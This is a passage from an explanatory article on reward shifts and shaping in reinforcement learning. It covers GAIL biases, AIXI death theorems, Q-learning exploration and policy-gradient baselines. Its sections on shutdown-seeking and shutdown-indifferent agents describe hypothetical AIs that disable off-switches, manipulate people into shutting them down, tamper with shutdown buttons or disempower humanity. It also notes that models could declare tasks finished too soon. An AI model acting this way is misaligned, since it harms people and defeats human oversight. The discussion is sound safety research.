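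If episodes end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't automatically vanish, so the potential of every terminal state is usually set to zero. In the pit example, without discounting, let the potential of each non-terminal state be minus its distance from the goal, which is −10 at the start. Each step towards the goal then gains 1, which cancels its reward of −1, and the return for reaching the goal rises from −10 to 0. If the pit's potential is zero, the return for entering it also rises by 10, from −7 to 3, so the agent still prefers the pit by 3.

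Suppose the designer overlooks this condition and gives the pit a potential of −8 because it is eight steps from the goal. The pit's return rises by only 2, to −5, and the agent prefers the goal. The designer may welcome this result, but the agent is now solving a different task, because the potential acts as an extra penalty of 8 for ending in the pit. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking the condition can change which policy the agent learns. Programs that learn their potentials need particular care, since learning does not by itself make terminal potentials zero.

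Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for discounted tasks that never end. Apart from constant shifts and multiplication by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition to the rewards that preserves the best policies whatever the environment's transition probabilities and original rewards are. Other additions can still preserve them in a particular environment. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly a program finds the best policies.

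### When a program learns its rewards from an expert

Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the sign of the rewards. In imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations, a detail of the method can make all the rewards positive or all negative.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a common method, trains two programs together. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, and estimates the probability D that each move came from the expert. The agent is a reinforcement learner whose reward depends on D. Some versions use −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and others use log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so moves that look more like the expert's earn higher rewards. But when the discriminator can't distinguish the two and D is 0.5, the agent receives 0.69 per step under the first formula and −0.69 under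 the second.

Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the sign of the rewards affects what the agent prefers when a program assigns the terminal state a value of zero. Positive rewards then give the agent a reason to prolong the episode (survival bias), while negative rewards give it a reason to end the episode early (termination bias).

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when survival bias can keep an agent from finishing even with an ideal discriminator, which gives a reward of R for each expert move and 0 for any other. The agent can copy the expert until one step before the goal. It can then finish for a last reward of R, or alternate forever between a wrong move and an expert move, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²) from that point. Looping is at least as good as finishing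 whenever γ is 0.618 or more, however long the expert's path is. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much.

They then tested several rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and open a door. Only reaching the goal or running out of time ends these episodes. In the other three, a mistake can also end the episode. GoToDoor has four doors, any of which ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift it must cross a room without touching lava. The figures are success rates over three random seeds, with 20 trajectories for each.

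| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, with a separate reward for the terminal state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

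The constant penalty shows termination bias most clearly, because the agent learns nothing from the expert. It still solves Empty every time, since reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties before time runs out. In RedBlueDoors it never succeeds, presumably because going straight to the blue door ends the episode sooner. In GoToDoor, an agent that opens the nearest door should find the red one a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues report a rate of 0.25 in their text but 0.38 in their results table. Learned negative rewards do much better than a constant, because the discriminator gives larger penalties to moves that don't look like the expert's.

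Kostrikov and colleagues address the problem by learning a reward for the terminal state instead of leaving it at zero. This treats the terminal state like any other, as a safe shift does. Jena and colleagues object that this method can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one if both lead to the same terminal state, and their results fit that objection. However, they tested their own variant of the method, which learns only from the agent's current behaviour, while the original can reuse older experience.

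The proposed remedy is a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. If an ideal discriminator gives R for an expert move and −R for any other, the loop before the goal has a negative value, so the agent finishes. The neutral reward had the best success rate in all three tasks with wrong endings, but its lead over the always-negative reward was small, at about two, five and seven trajectories out of 60. It also isn't neutral throughout training. While the agent is still clumsy, the discriminator may give nearly all its moves a D below 0.5, which makes nearly all its rewards negative and again gives the agent an incentive to end early.

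*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. All three nominally implement the same algorithm, so a good score on a task with episodes of varying length may be due more to the sign of the reward in the code than to successful imitation.

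### Comparisons that cannot reveal the shift

Programs can also learn a reward from people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the stretch with the larger total reward, and the two stretches are normally the same length. A shift then adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference between them doesn't change. In the pit example, these comparisons are the same at c = 0 and c = 1/2, even though the agent should choose the pit in one case and the goal in the other.

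Freire and colleagues saw this happen with a preference-based learner. In their EarlyTerm tasks, all segments of the same length have the same total reward, so comparing them gave the learner no information. It kept the arbitrary reward it had started with, and did as well as the expert in some runs and no better than chance in others.

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on total reward may fail to identify the reward function when trajectories from the same state can differ in length. In their analysis, preferences based on regret don't have this problem, because regret depends on the best policy, which a shift can change. Using regret helps only if people judge by it. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would also give the learner some information about c.

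### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to prove things about very capable agents. After each action, AIXI receives a percept, which is an observation and a reward.

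AIXI's model of the world has an odd feature, which is that the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If h is the history so far, a is the next action and ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e, the probability of death is

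L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all percepts. If they add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step.

When the probabilities in an agent's model sum to less than one, the missing probability L is equivalent to the probability of entering a death state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. The proof compares the sums of expected rewards with and without the death state. Adding the death state adds only terms with a reward of zero, so every policy has the same value in both versions. An agent with missing probability therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though its model doesn't explicitly assign death a value.

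Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment and maximises its expected return. Both concern an action that leads to certain, immediate death, which has value zero.

Under Theorem 7, an agent will not choose death if its rewards are bounded and never negative. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, so the agent prefers that action to death.

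By Theorem 8, if rewards are bounded and all negative, the agent will take a fatal action whenever one is available. A fatal action has value zero, which is higher than the negative value of any action that might let the agent survive. The rewards must be strictly negative, because if the agent could also wait forever with zero reward, waiting would have the same value as death.

So death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1 from every reward, which puts them between −1 and 0, makes it the best. This doesn't happen if the designer includes the death state in the model and subtracts 1 from its reward too.

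The results are less simple for AIXI itself, which has to learn about its environment. It never observes its own death, so surviving a danger always counts as evidence that there was no danger. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two worlds that differ only in that one has a 10% chance of death at each step. After 20 steps its odds for the dangerous world have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and after 50 steps to about 0.005. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never rise, and that under mild conditions AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero for the actions it actually takes. An agent that seeks death by risky means and keeps surviving would therefore become increasingly confident that those means don't work, though it could still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

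### What follows for trained language models

The agent in Theorem 8 calculates the expected sum of its future rewards and chooses the action with the largest sum. Training a language model with rewards instead changes its parameters so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely, and in ordinary use the model receives no rewards. The theorems don't address whether such training produces a system that pursues future reward, so Theorem 8 doesn't show that a language model trained on negative rewards wants to be switched off, nor does Theorem 7 show that one trained on positive rewards will protect itself. Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently from theirs.

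In training, an episode may be a single answer, and finishing it doesn't shut down the model. If the model gets one reward for each complete answer, a shift adds the same c to every answer's reward, regardless of length, so the order of the answers stays the same.

The reasoning from the pit example does apply if each word or each step of a task carries a penalty, because shorter outputs then receive a smaller total penalty. A model trained to carry out long tasks this way could learn to give up early or declare the work finished too soon. This would be termination bias, which doesn't require the model to have any attitude toward its own shutdown.

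### Shutdown as a safety feature

Martin and colleagues suggest that Theorem 8 might be useful as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI once it becomes dangerously capable. An agent that seeks its own death would end itself as soon as it could, so nobody would have to specify or enforce a list of forbidden behaviours. They call the proposal tentative because such an agent is itself dangerous and it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to end its existence.

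*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops this into a full proposal. Developers would give an AI shutdown as its only final goal and then put obstacles in its way. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open, and offer the AI access in exchange for useful work. The AI would do the work unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off rather than use the skill against people. In terms of the pit example, the developers try to make useful work the easiest way to end the episode until the AI acquires a dangerous ability.

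Goldstein and Robinson see two other advantages to shutdown as a goal. It is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. It also avoids what they call entrenchment, because an AI that has shut down can't keep acting. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain it has made them, so it always has a reason to keep checking and making more.

They suggest training such an AI by giving it a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button. The AI might then come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. They mention the consistently negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible way to avoid this.

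Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection in 2015, which is that an AI that wants to be switched off has a reason to manipulate people into doing it. It might frighten or annoy them, for example. The AI is then either unsafe, because the manipulation harms people, or useless, because they keep switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the developers can learn from each failure and try again. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, they can change its environment so that it no longer benefits from misbehaving. One method is a slow shutdown, which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can't do anything to speed up the process. An AI that expects this may find it quicker to do the work than to misbehave.

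This reply is convincing when failures do little harm, as with the pictures. It is much weaker when the AI can bring about its own shutdown in a way that does great harm. Goldstein and Robinson give several examples in their footnotes. An AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people. An AI that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world. An AI that feared its first attempt would fail might try to disempower humanity beforehand, so that nobody could prevent a second attempt.

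They answer the last case by saying that an attack on humanity might provoke people into blocking the shutdown, so a simple attempt to shut down is more reliable. People who notice such an attack can also let the AI shut down at once. This argument seems right for an AI that might lose the fight, but less convincing for one that expects to win.

Two parts of their case are also in tension. They suggest that an AI seeking permanent shutdown has less reason to protect itself beforehand than one seeking temporary shutdown. But their answer to manipulation relies on people starting again with a new version. If the AI counts the new version as itself, it has a reason to make sure nobody can start that version.

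A very capable AI might also shut down before doing any work. Goldstein and Robinson accept this. They say it would show the developers that the obstacles were too weak, and that it would be better than learning this from an AI with some other goal. They also propose using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process and giving deployed systems ordinary goals. The deployed systems would then be more useful but would lack the tripwire. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) treats the shutdown goal as a failsafe to combine with other safety methods.

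The proposal looks most useful for testing systems whose worst possible failure is tolerable. If an AI could do irreversible damage on its way to shutdown, most of the safety would have to come from the obstacles around it and the definition of shutdown rather than from the goal itself.

### Indifference to the length of the episode

Another option is an agent that neither seeks nor resists shutdown. Soares and colleagues tried to achieve this by balancing the value of the agent's ordinary goals against the value of shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that training could produce such a precise balance.

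Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why an agent's indifference between a short trajectory and a long one is fragile. Under apparently innocuous conditions, slightly improving the long trajectory makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, while slightly improving the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. In the pit example, the agent is exactly indifferent only at c = 3/8.

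Thornley's solution is to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. He counts an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. His agent chooses at random between a short trajectory and a long one, and still does so if the long one is improved, but it reliably picks the better of two long ones. An agent that gives every trajectory a single number and picks the highest can't behave this way. Shifting the rewards doesn't change the preferences of Thornley's agent, because a shift adds the same amount to all trajectories of a given length and so can only change comparisons between different lengths.

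Most real choices are gambles, in which each option could lead to any of several episode lengths. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, his agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose the agent can leave its off-switch alone, which gives a 90% chance of early shutdown, or give something up to disable the switch, which cuts the chance to 10%. The utilities are as follows.

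| Option | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Disable the switch | 0.9 | 9 | 8.19 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch, because that makes the late shutdown much more likely. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column and leaves the switch alone, because that is better in both. It can still be useful, since it tries to do as well as possible at each length. But it has no reason to avoid an accident merely because the accident would stop it sooner, which could be a drawback in a robot that people want to keep running.

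To train such agents, Thornley proposes giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length, while hiding which lengths they chose before. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices can only vary them by choosing at random. He reports that the method worked well when he and his coauthors tested it on simple reinforcement-learning agents. It would be harder to use on a language model that can read a record of its past actions, since the method depends on the agent not knowing them.

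## How do penalties change what a value-learning agent explores?

Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. But it can affect whether a program ever finds that policy, because many programs choose actions by comparing value estimates, and the subtraction can change whether the starting estimates are too high or too low.

Q-learning is the standard example. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the action value for every action in every state. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it replaces the estimate with

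Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what follows. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that the program closes. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

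Because of this update, starting values of zero encourage exploration when every reward is negative. No estimate can rise above zero, and trying an action for the first time lowers its estimate below zero, so even a greedy learner tries every action in a state before repeating any. Such starting values are called optimistic because they are higher than the true values.

### Two actions, worked through

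In a simple example, a single state has two actions, the better giving −1 and the worse −2. Each action ends the episode, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves the action's estimate halfway to its reward. Adding 3 to both rewards makes them 2 and 1. The table shows a greedy learner that happens to begin with the worse action in both cases.

| Episode | Rewards −1 and −2: action taken | Estimates (better, worse) | Rewards 2 and 1: action taken | Estimates (better, worse) |
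|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0, 0 | | 0, 0 |
| 1 | worse | 0, −1 | worse | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | better | −0.5, −1 | worse | 0, 0.75 |
| 3 | better | −0.75, −1 | worse | 0, 0.875 |
| 4 | better | −0.875, −1 | worse | 0, 0.9375 |

With penalties, a learner that starts with the worse action switches after one episode and stays with the better one, whose estimate approaches −1 without passing it. With positive rewards, the worse action's estimate immediately rises above the untried action's, so the learner never switches. If it breaks the first tie at random, it has an even chance of choosing the worse action and earning 1 less per episode than it could, for ever.

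Starting the estimates at 3 instead of 0 fixes the second case. The worse action's estimate drops to 2, the learner switches, and every later estimate is 3 higher than in the penalty case. The learner's exploration depends on where the estimates start relative to the rewards.

For a task in which every step gives the same reward r until the agent reaches a goal, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat show in *Reward function and initial values* that early exploration depends on whether the initial value estimates are above or below r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving r forever. If the estimates start above this threshold, the first visit to a state lowers its estimates and the learner moves on to places it hasn't seen. If they start below it, visits raise the estimates and the learner keeps returning to familiar places. Matignon and colleagues call this "moving round in circles". If the estimates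 start exactly at the threshold, the learner wanders at random. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, the threshold is −10, so estimates that start at zero are well above it. If the reward is zero until the goal, the threshold is zero, so estimates that start at zero are exactly at it.

In one experiment, a simulated mouse searched for cheese in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, with a reward of 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere. Mice that started with positive value estimates found the cheese sooner in the first trials than mice that started at zero. After some trials they took longer, because they were still exploring, and higher starting values made this worse. There are no results for starting values below zero because the mouse took too long to reach the cheese.

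Optimistic values guarantee that each action is tried once, but a single trial can be misleading. Suppose the better action in the table usually gives −1 but gives −5 one time in ten, for an average of −1.4. If the −5 comes on the first try, the estimate drops to −2.5. The worse action's estimate never falls below −2, so the greedy learner never tries the better action again. Programs therefore usually also take a random action a small fraction of the time, a rule known as ε-greedy.

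### A reward that arrives only at the goal

In some environments, it matters greatly whether the learner receives a penalty per step or a reward at the goal. One example is a row of 20 rooms with the goal beyond the last. Each room has one door to the next room and one that leads back to the first. If the only reward is at the goal, every value estimate stays at zero until the learner first reaches the goal. Until then the learner picks doors at random and needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million choices on average. Each additional room doubles that number.

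If every door instead gives a reward of −1, with a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, the learner reaches the goal within 650 choices, however it breaks ties. Each choice lowers the sum of all the estimates by 1, apart from a correction that never adds up to more than 20. No estimate can fall below the true value of its action, and the true values of all 40 doors add up to −630, so the sum can't fall below −630. This limits how many choices the learner can make before it reaches the goal.

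In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Koenig and Simmons proved that plain Q-learning can reach a goal without prior knowledge and without taking exponential time if the designer changes either the task's representation or the starting values. Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge often needs exponential time or a more elaborate algorithm. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), also by Koenig and Simmons, describes the change of representation as "penalizing the agent for action executions".

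With n states, the agent reaches the goal in O(n³) steps. This bound assumes that actions are deterministic, that the agent knows which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that no two actions in a state lead to the same next state, although this assumption is easy to drop. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, show that no algorithm without prior knowledge can improve on this order in the worst case. They construct an environment in which every such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. An unlucky agent tries all the actions that lead away from the goal before the one that leads towards it, and after most of these mistakes it has to go back through states it already knows.

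In some environments, though, a learner that also builds a map can need far fewer steps, because the map lets it take the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one environment with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version with a map needs at most 3,974. The map requires extra computation between actions, and it doesn't help the learner choose among actions it has never tried.

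### Why a shaping reward acts like a starting value

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a Q-learner with this addition behaves exactly like one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s).

The proof compares the brackets in the two update rules. The learner with shaping has γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in its reward. The other learner gets the same two terms from its estimates, with γΦ(s′) from the estimate of the next state and −Φ(s) from the old estimate that it subtracts. Both learners therefore make the same correction after every experience, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it can't affect a greedy or ε-greedy choice.

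A constant shift is a special case of such shaping when the task never ends. In such a task with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward has the same effect on learning as raising every starting estimate by 10. If episodes end, the shift can also change what the agent prefers, as in the pit example, so a result attributed to better exploration may come partly from a different goal.

Shaping can also do harm in the same way. A potential that is too low gives the learner pessimistic starting values, and Wiewiora warns that the learner may then take exponential time to find the goal, even though shaping doesn't change the best policy.

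### Shifting the rewards of a neural network

Unlike a table, a neural network doesn't hold a separate estimate for every action in every state. An update in one state also changes the estimates in others, so the optimism about an untried action may disappear before the learner tries it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, argue that enough of this optimism remains to be useful. A new network's outputs are close to zero, so the designer can make them optimistic by shifting all rewards down, or pessimistic by shifting all rewards up. The researchers assume that the outputs for very unfamiliar actions stay near zero during training, which is certain only for a table.

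Most of their experiments fit this account:

- In square mazes, a downward shift made no difference up to size 10 but helped at sizes 15 and 20, where a learner without extra exploration struggled.
- In Mountain Car and four small navigation tasks, subtracting 0.5 from each reward improved a standard deep Q-learner, averaged over 10 runs.
- In Humanoid, where the agent controls a simulated human body and good agents earn about 5 per step, subtracting 5 raised final performance by about 60%, while adding 5 slowed learning and led to a worse result.
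- In two robot-arm tasks the default reward is −1 until the arm succeeds and 0 afterwards. Changing this to 0 and +1 severely slowed learning.

The Humanoid figure is the most striking but also hard to interpret. Episodes in that environment normally end when the body falls over, so subtracting 5 may have changed both how much the agent gained by staying upright and how it explored.

The account also explains why curiosity bonuses, which are extra rewards for unfamiliar states, can make a learner do worse. Sun and colleagues added one popular bonus to a deep Q-learner, which always did worse than the same learner without it. At the start every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus shifts the rewards for all of them upward. The agent also gets the bonus only after reaching a new state, so the bonus doesn't help a greedy learner get there in the first place. When they subtracted a constant so that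 the bonus was never positive, the bonus helped.

Optimism hurts performance when an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself, because no experience corrects a high estimate for an untried action. In this setting, Sun and colleagues found that shifting the rewards up, by 8 in most tasks, improved performance, while shifting them down made it worse.

The researchers have no theory for choosing the constant. In the navigation tasks, shifts between −1 and −2.5 worked well, but larger ones made the agent spend too much of its limited time exploring. When the agent learned from recorded data, the best upward shift was 1 in one task and 50 in another. As a partial solution, they train three networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and pick one at random for each episode. This beat the standard algorithm in all five simulated-movement tasks they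 tried, but it required more computation.

### A later test, and another possible explanation

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests reward shifts on a problem with a known near-optimal policy. A genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits, and each evaluation shows how many bits of a candidate string are right. In each round, a deep Q-learner chooses how many candidates the algorithm generates. Its reward is the number of additional correct bits minus the number of evaluations, so most rewards are negative even before a shift.

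That did not ensure enough exploration. The learner often settled on the smallest number of candidates almost everywhere, and raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% didn't solve the problem. Subtracting a further constant worked much better. The table gives the average number of evaluations that the best policy from each training run needed, so lower is better.

| Constant added to each reward | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
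|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 282 | 679 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| 0 | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Chosen from early rewards | 250 | 542 | 1,179 | 1,830 |
| (Formula from theory, no learning) | 272 | 583 | 1,233 | 1,883 |
| (Near-optimal policy) | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

The best constant depends on the size of the problem, so Nguyen and colleagues propose calculating it by collecting 10,000 steps of random behaviour, taking the median reward, and subtracting a fifth of the median's absolute value. The rule does well here. At n = 2,000 the learner needed about 13,600 evaluations, slightly more than the 13,362 needed with the formula from theory. However, they chose the fraction based on which constants had worked on this same problem, and they expect it may need tuning elsewhere.

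They attribute the improvement to exploration, and they found that the shifted learner changed its policy more often during training. Another possible explanation is that a constant penalty per round rewards finishing in fewer rounds, since a search ends when it finds the string. This favours generating more candidates in each round, which counters the learner's bad habit. Adding 5 to each round's reward has the reverse effect. The smallest setting uses about two evaluations per round, so each extra round earns roughly +3 and the learner gains by never finishing. Raising the network's starting estimates while leaving the rewards unchanged would show how much of the effect is due to exploration.

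### Rare gains and rare losses

Gains and losses also differ in a simpler problem with no states. In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of d actions, and each action has an outcome between 0 and 1 that an opponent may have chosen. The regret is the difference between the agent's total and that of the best single action. If the agent sees every action's outcome after each round, the best achievable regret is of order √(T log d) for both gains and losses, because subtracting each loss from 1 turns it into a gain without changing the regret.

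Kwon and Perchet (2015), in *Gains and Losses Are Fundamentally Different in Regret Minimization*, add one assumption: in each round at most s of the actions have an outcome other than zero. The subtraction then no longer works, because it turns a few losses and many zeros into gains for nearly every action. They prove that the best achievable regret becomes

- √(T log s) for gains
- √(T s log d / d) for losses

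up to constant factors. With 1,000 actions, 10 nonzero outcomes per round and a million rounds, these expressions are about 1,517 and 263.

When gains are rare, the opponent can give them all to the same 10 actions. The agent then has to find the best of those 10, which is as hard as if the other 990 did not exist. When losses are rare, concentrating them on 10 actions doesn't work, because an agent that knew which 10 were risky would take any other and lose nothing. The opponent has to spread the losses out, and then even a randomly chosen action is safe in 99% of rounds. The best single action loses at most Ts/d in total, or 10,000 here, and an existing algorithm has small regret when that loss is small. Adding actions without adding losses therefore makes the problem easier. Kwon and Perchet's example is a computer network in which a single server failure affects only a few of the possible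 routes.

The advantage shrinks when the agent sees only the outcome of the action it took, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The best achievable regret for losses then lies between √(Ts) and √(Ts log(d/s)), or between about 3,200 and 6,800 in the example, again ignoring constants. It no longer falls as the number of actions grows. For gains, Kwon and Perchet could only place it between √(Ts) and √(Td), or between about 3,200 and 31,600. They left open whether gains are harder in this setting, so the difference they proved applies only when the agent sees the outcome every action would have had.

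### The price of trying everything

An optimistic learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. In cliff walking, 11 combinations of square and move lead over the edge, each with a penalty of 100. A greedy learner whose estimates start at zero falls at least 11 times if it visits all those squares often enough. It collects at least 1,100 in penalties while learning a route whose total penalty is 13. With a learning rate of 0.1, it may fall more than once from the same square, because the first fall lowers the estimate only to about −10. At the end of the cliff farthest from the goal, the safe route has a total penalty of 11, so another fall can still look better than walking on.

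In simulation this hardly matters, because a fall only wastes some computing time before the program starts again. On a real robot, or with a patient, each of those trials could do damage. Koenig and Simmons also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which means the agent can always recover from its mistakes, so their bounds don't apply to an action that destroys the robot.

A designer who knows that an action is harmful can give that action a low starting value. If the estimate for stepping off the cliff starts at −100, the learner never takes that step, and its estimates for all other actions stay optimistic. A shaping potential can't do this, because it raises or lowers the values of all the actions in a state together. The learner can also make its first mistakes in a model of the environment, which helps as long as the model correctly predicts which actions are harmful.

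Both remedies require someone to know about the harm beforehand. If nobody does, pessimistic starting values will keep the agent away from many harmful actions, but only because they keep it away from nearly everything it hasn't tried, including the actions with the smallest penalties.

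## What does a policy-gradient learner do when every attempt is penalised?

Unlike Q-learning, which compares value estimates, a policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. In the simplest version it keeps a number θ for each action, the action's preference, and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θₓ)

The sum runs over all the actions. The learner picks an action at random with these probabilities, receives a reward r, and changes the preferences by

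- α(r − b)(1 − π(a)) for the action a that it took
- −α(r − b)π(x) for every other action x

Here α is the learning rate, b is the baseline, and r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Without a baseline (b = 0), a learner that receives only penalties makes every action it takes less likely, including the best one.

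### One update, with and without a baseline

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and the learning rate is 1. If the learner takes the best action without a baseline, its preference for that action changes by −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5. The probabilities become about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26, so the best action is no longer the most likely.

The usual baseline is the average reward under the current policy, which is −1.7 here. The best action then has an advantage of 0.7, and taking it raises its preference by 0.35. The probabilities become about 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15.

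The learner without a baseline still improves on average because it penalises the other actions more heavily than the best one. The table shows how the preference for the best action changes after each possible choice.

| Action taken | Probability | Reward | Change with no baseline | Change with a baseline of −1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.35 |
| Middle | 0.3 | −2 | +1.0 | +0.15 |
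| Worst | 0.2 | −3 | +1.5 | +0.65 |
| Average | | −1.7 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

The average update is the same with or without a baseline, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. The baseline adds −b(1 − π(x)) to an action's preference when the learner takes that action, which happens with probability π(x). It adds bπ(x) when the learner takes a different action, which happens with probability 1 − π(x). These contributions cancel on average. But individual updates vary much more without the baseline, with a variance of about 0.75 compared with 0.03.

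### Committal and non-committal learners

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that this reduction in variance, the usual textbook justification for baselines, doesn't fully explain their effect. A learner draws each sample from the policy it has just updated, so a chance result early on can affect everything that follows. If the baseline is low, most advantages are positive and the learner reinforces whatever it happens to do, which the paper calls committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the learner keeps moving away from what it has just done, which the paper calls non-committal behaviour.

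The update depends only on the difference r − b, so adding 3 to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 3. Without a baseline, a learner is therefore non-committal when the rewards are −1, −2 and −3 but committal when they are 2, 1 and 0, even though the best action is the same. Penalties lead this learner to try other actions, much as optimistic starting values do for a value learner.

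Chung and colleagues tested this on a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one with the smallest variance, so that both gave updates with the same variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. Some runs settled on the second-best action with the lower baseline, and some also did with the smallest-variance baseline.

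These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so a rare action causes a large change. Chung and colleagues prove that a learner using this method has a nonzero probability of getting stuck on the worse action and never trying the better one again. Translated into penalties, their example has two actions with rewards of −1 and −2 and a baseline of −3. Taking the worse action gives an advantage of +1, so the learner becomes more likely to take it again, and each repeat raises its probability further. In simulations with three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action, with the highest rate producing the 22%. The ordinary policy gradient can also favour actions it has already taken, but its updates don't grow without limit as an action becomes rare, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result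 in its favour for this problem.

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove that a natural policy gradient learner that uses the average reward as its baseline, with a suitable learning rate, converges to the best policy with probability one. Its expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it. Without the baseline, a run of bad choices with positive rewards can bring their probability exponentially close to 1. The baseline slows the fall in each action's probability enough that the learner keeps trying all of them.

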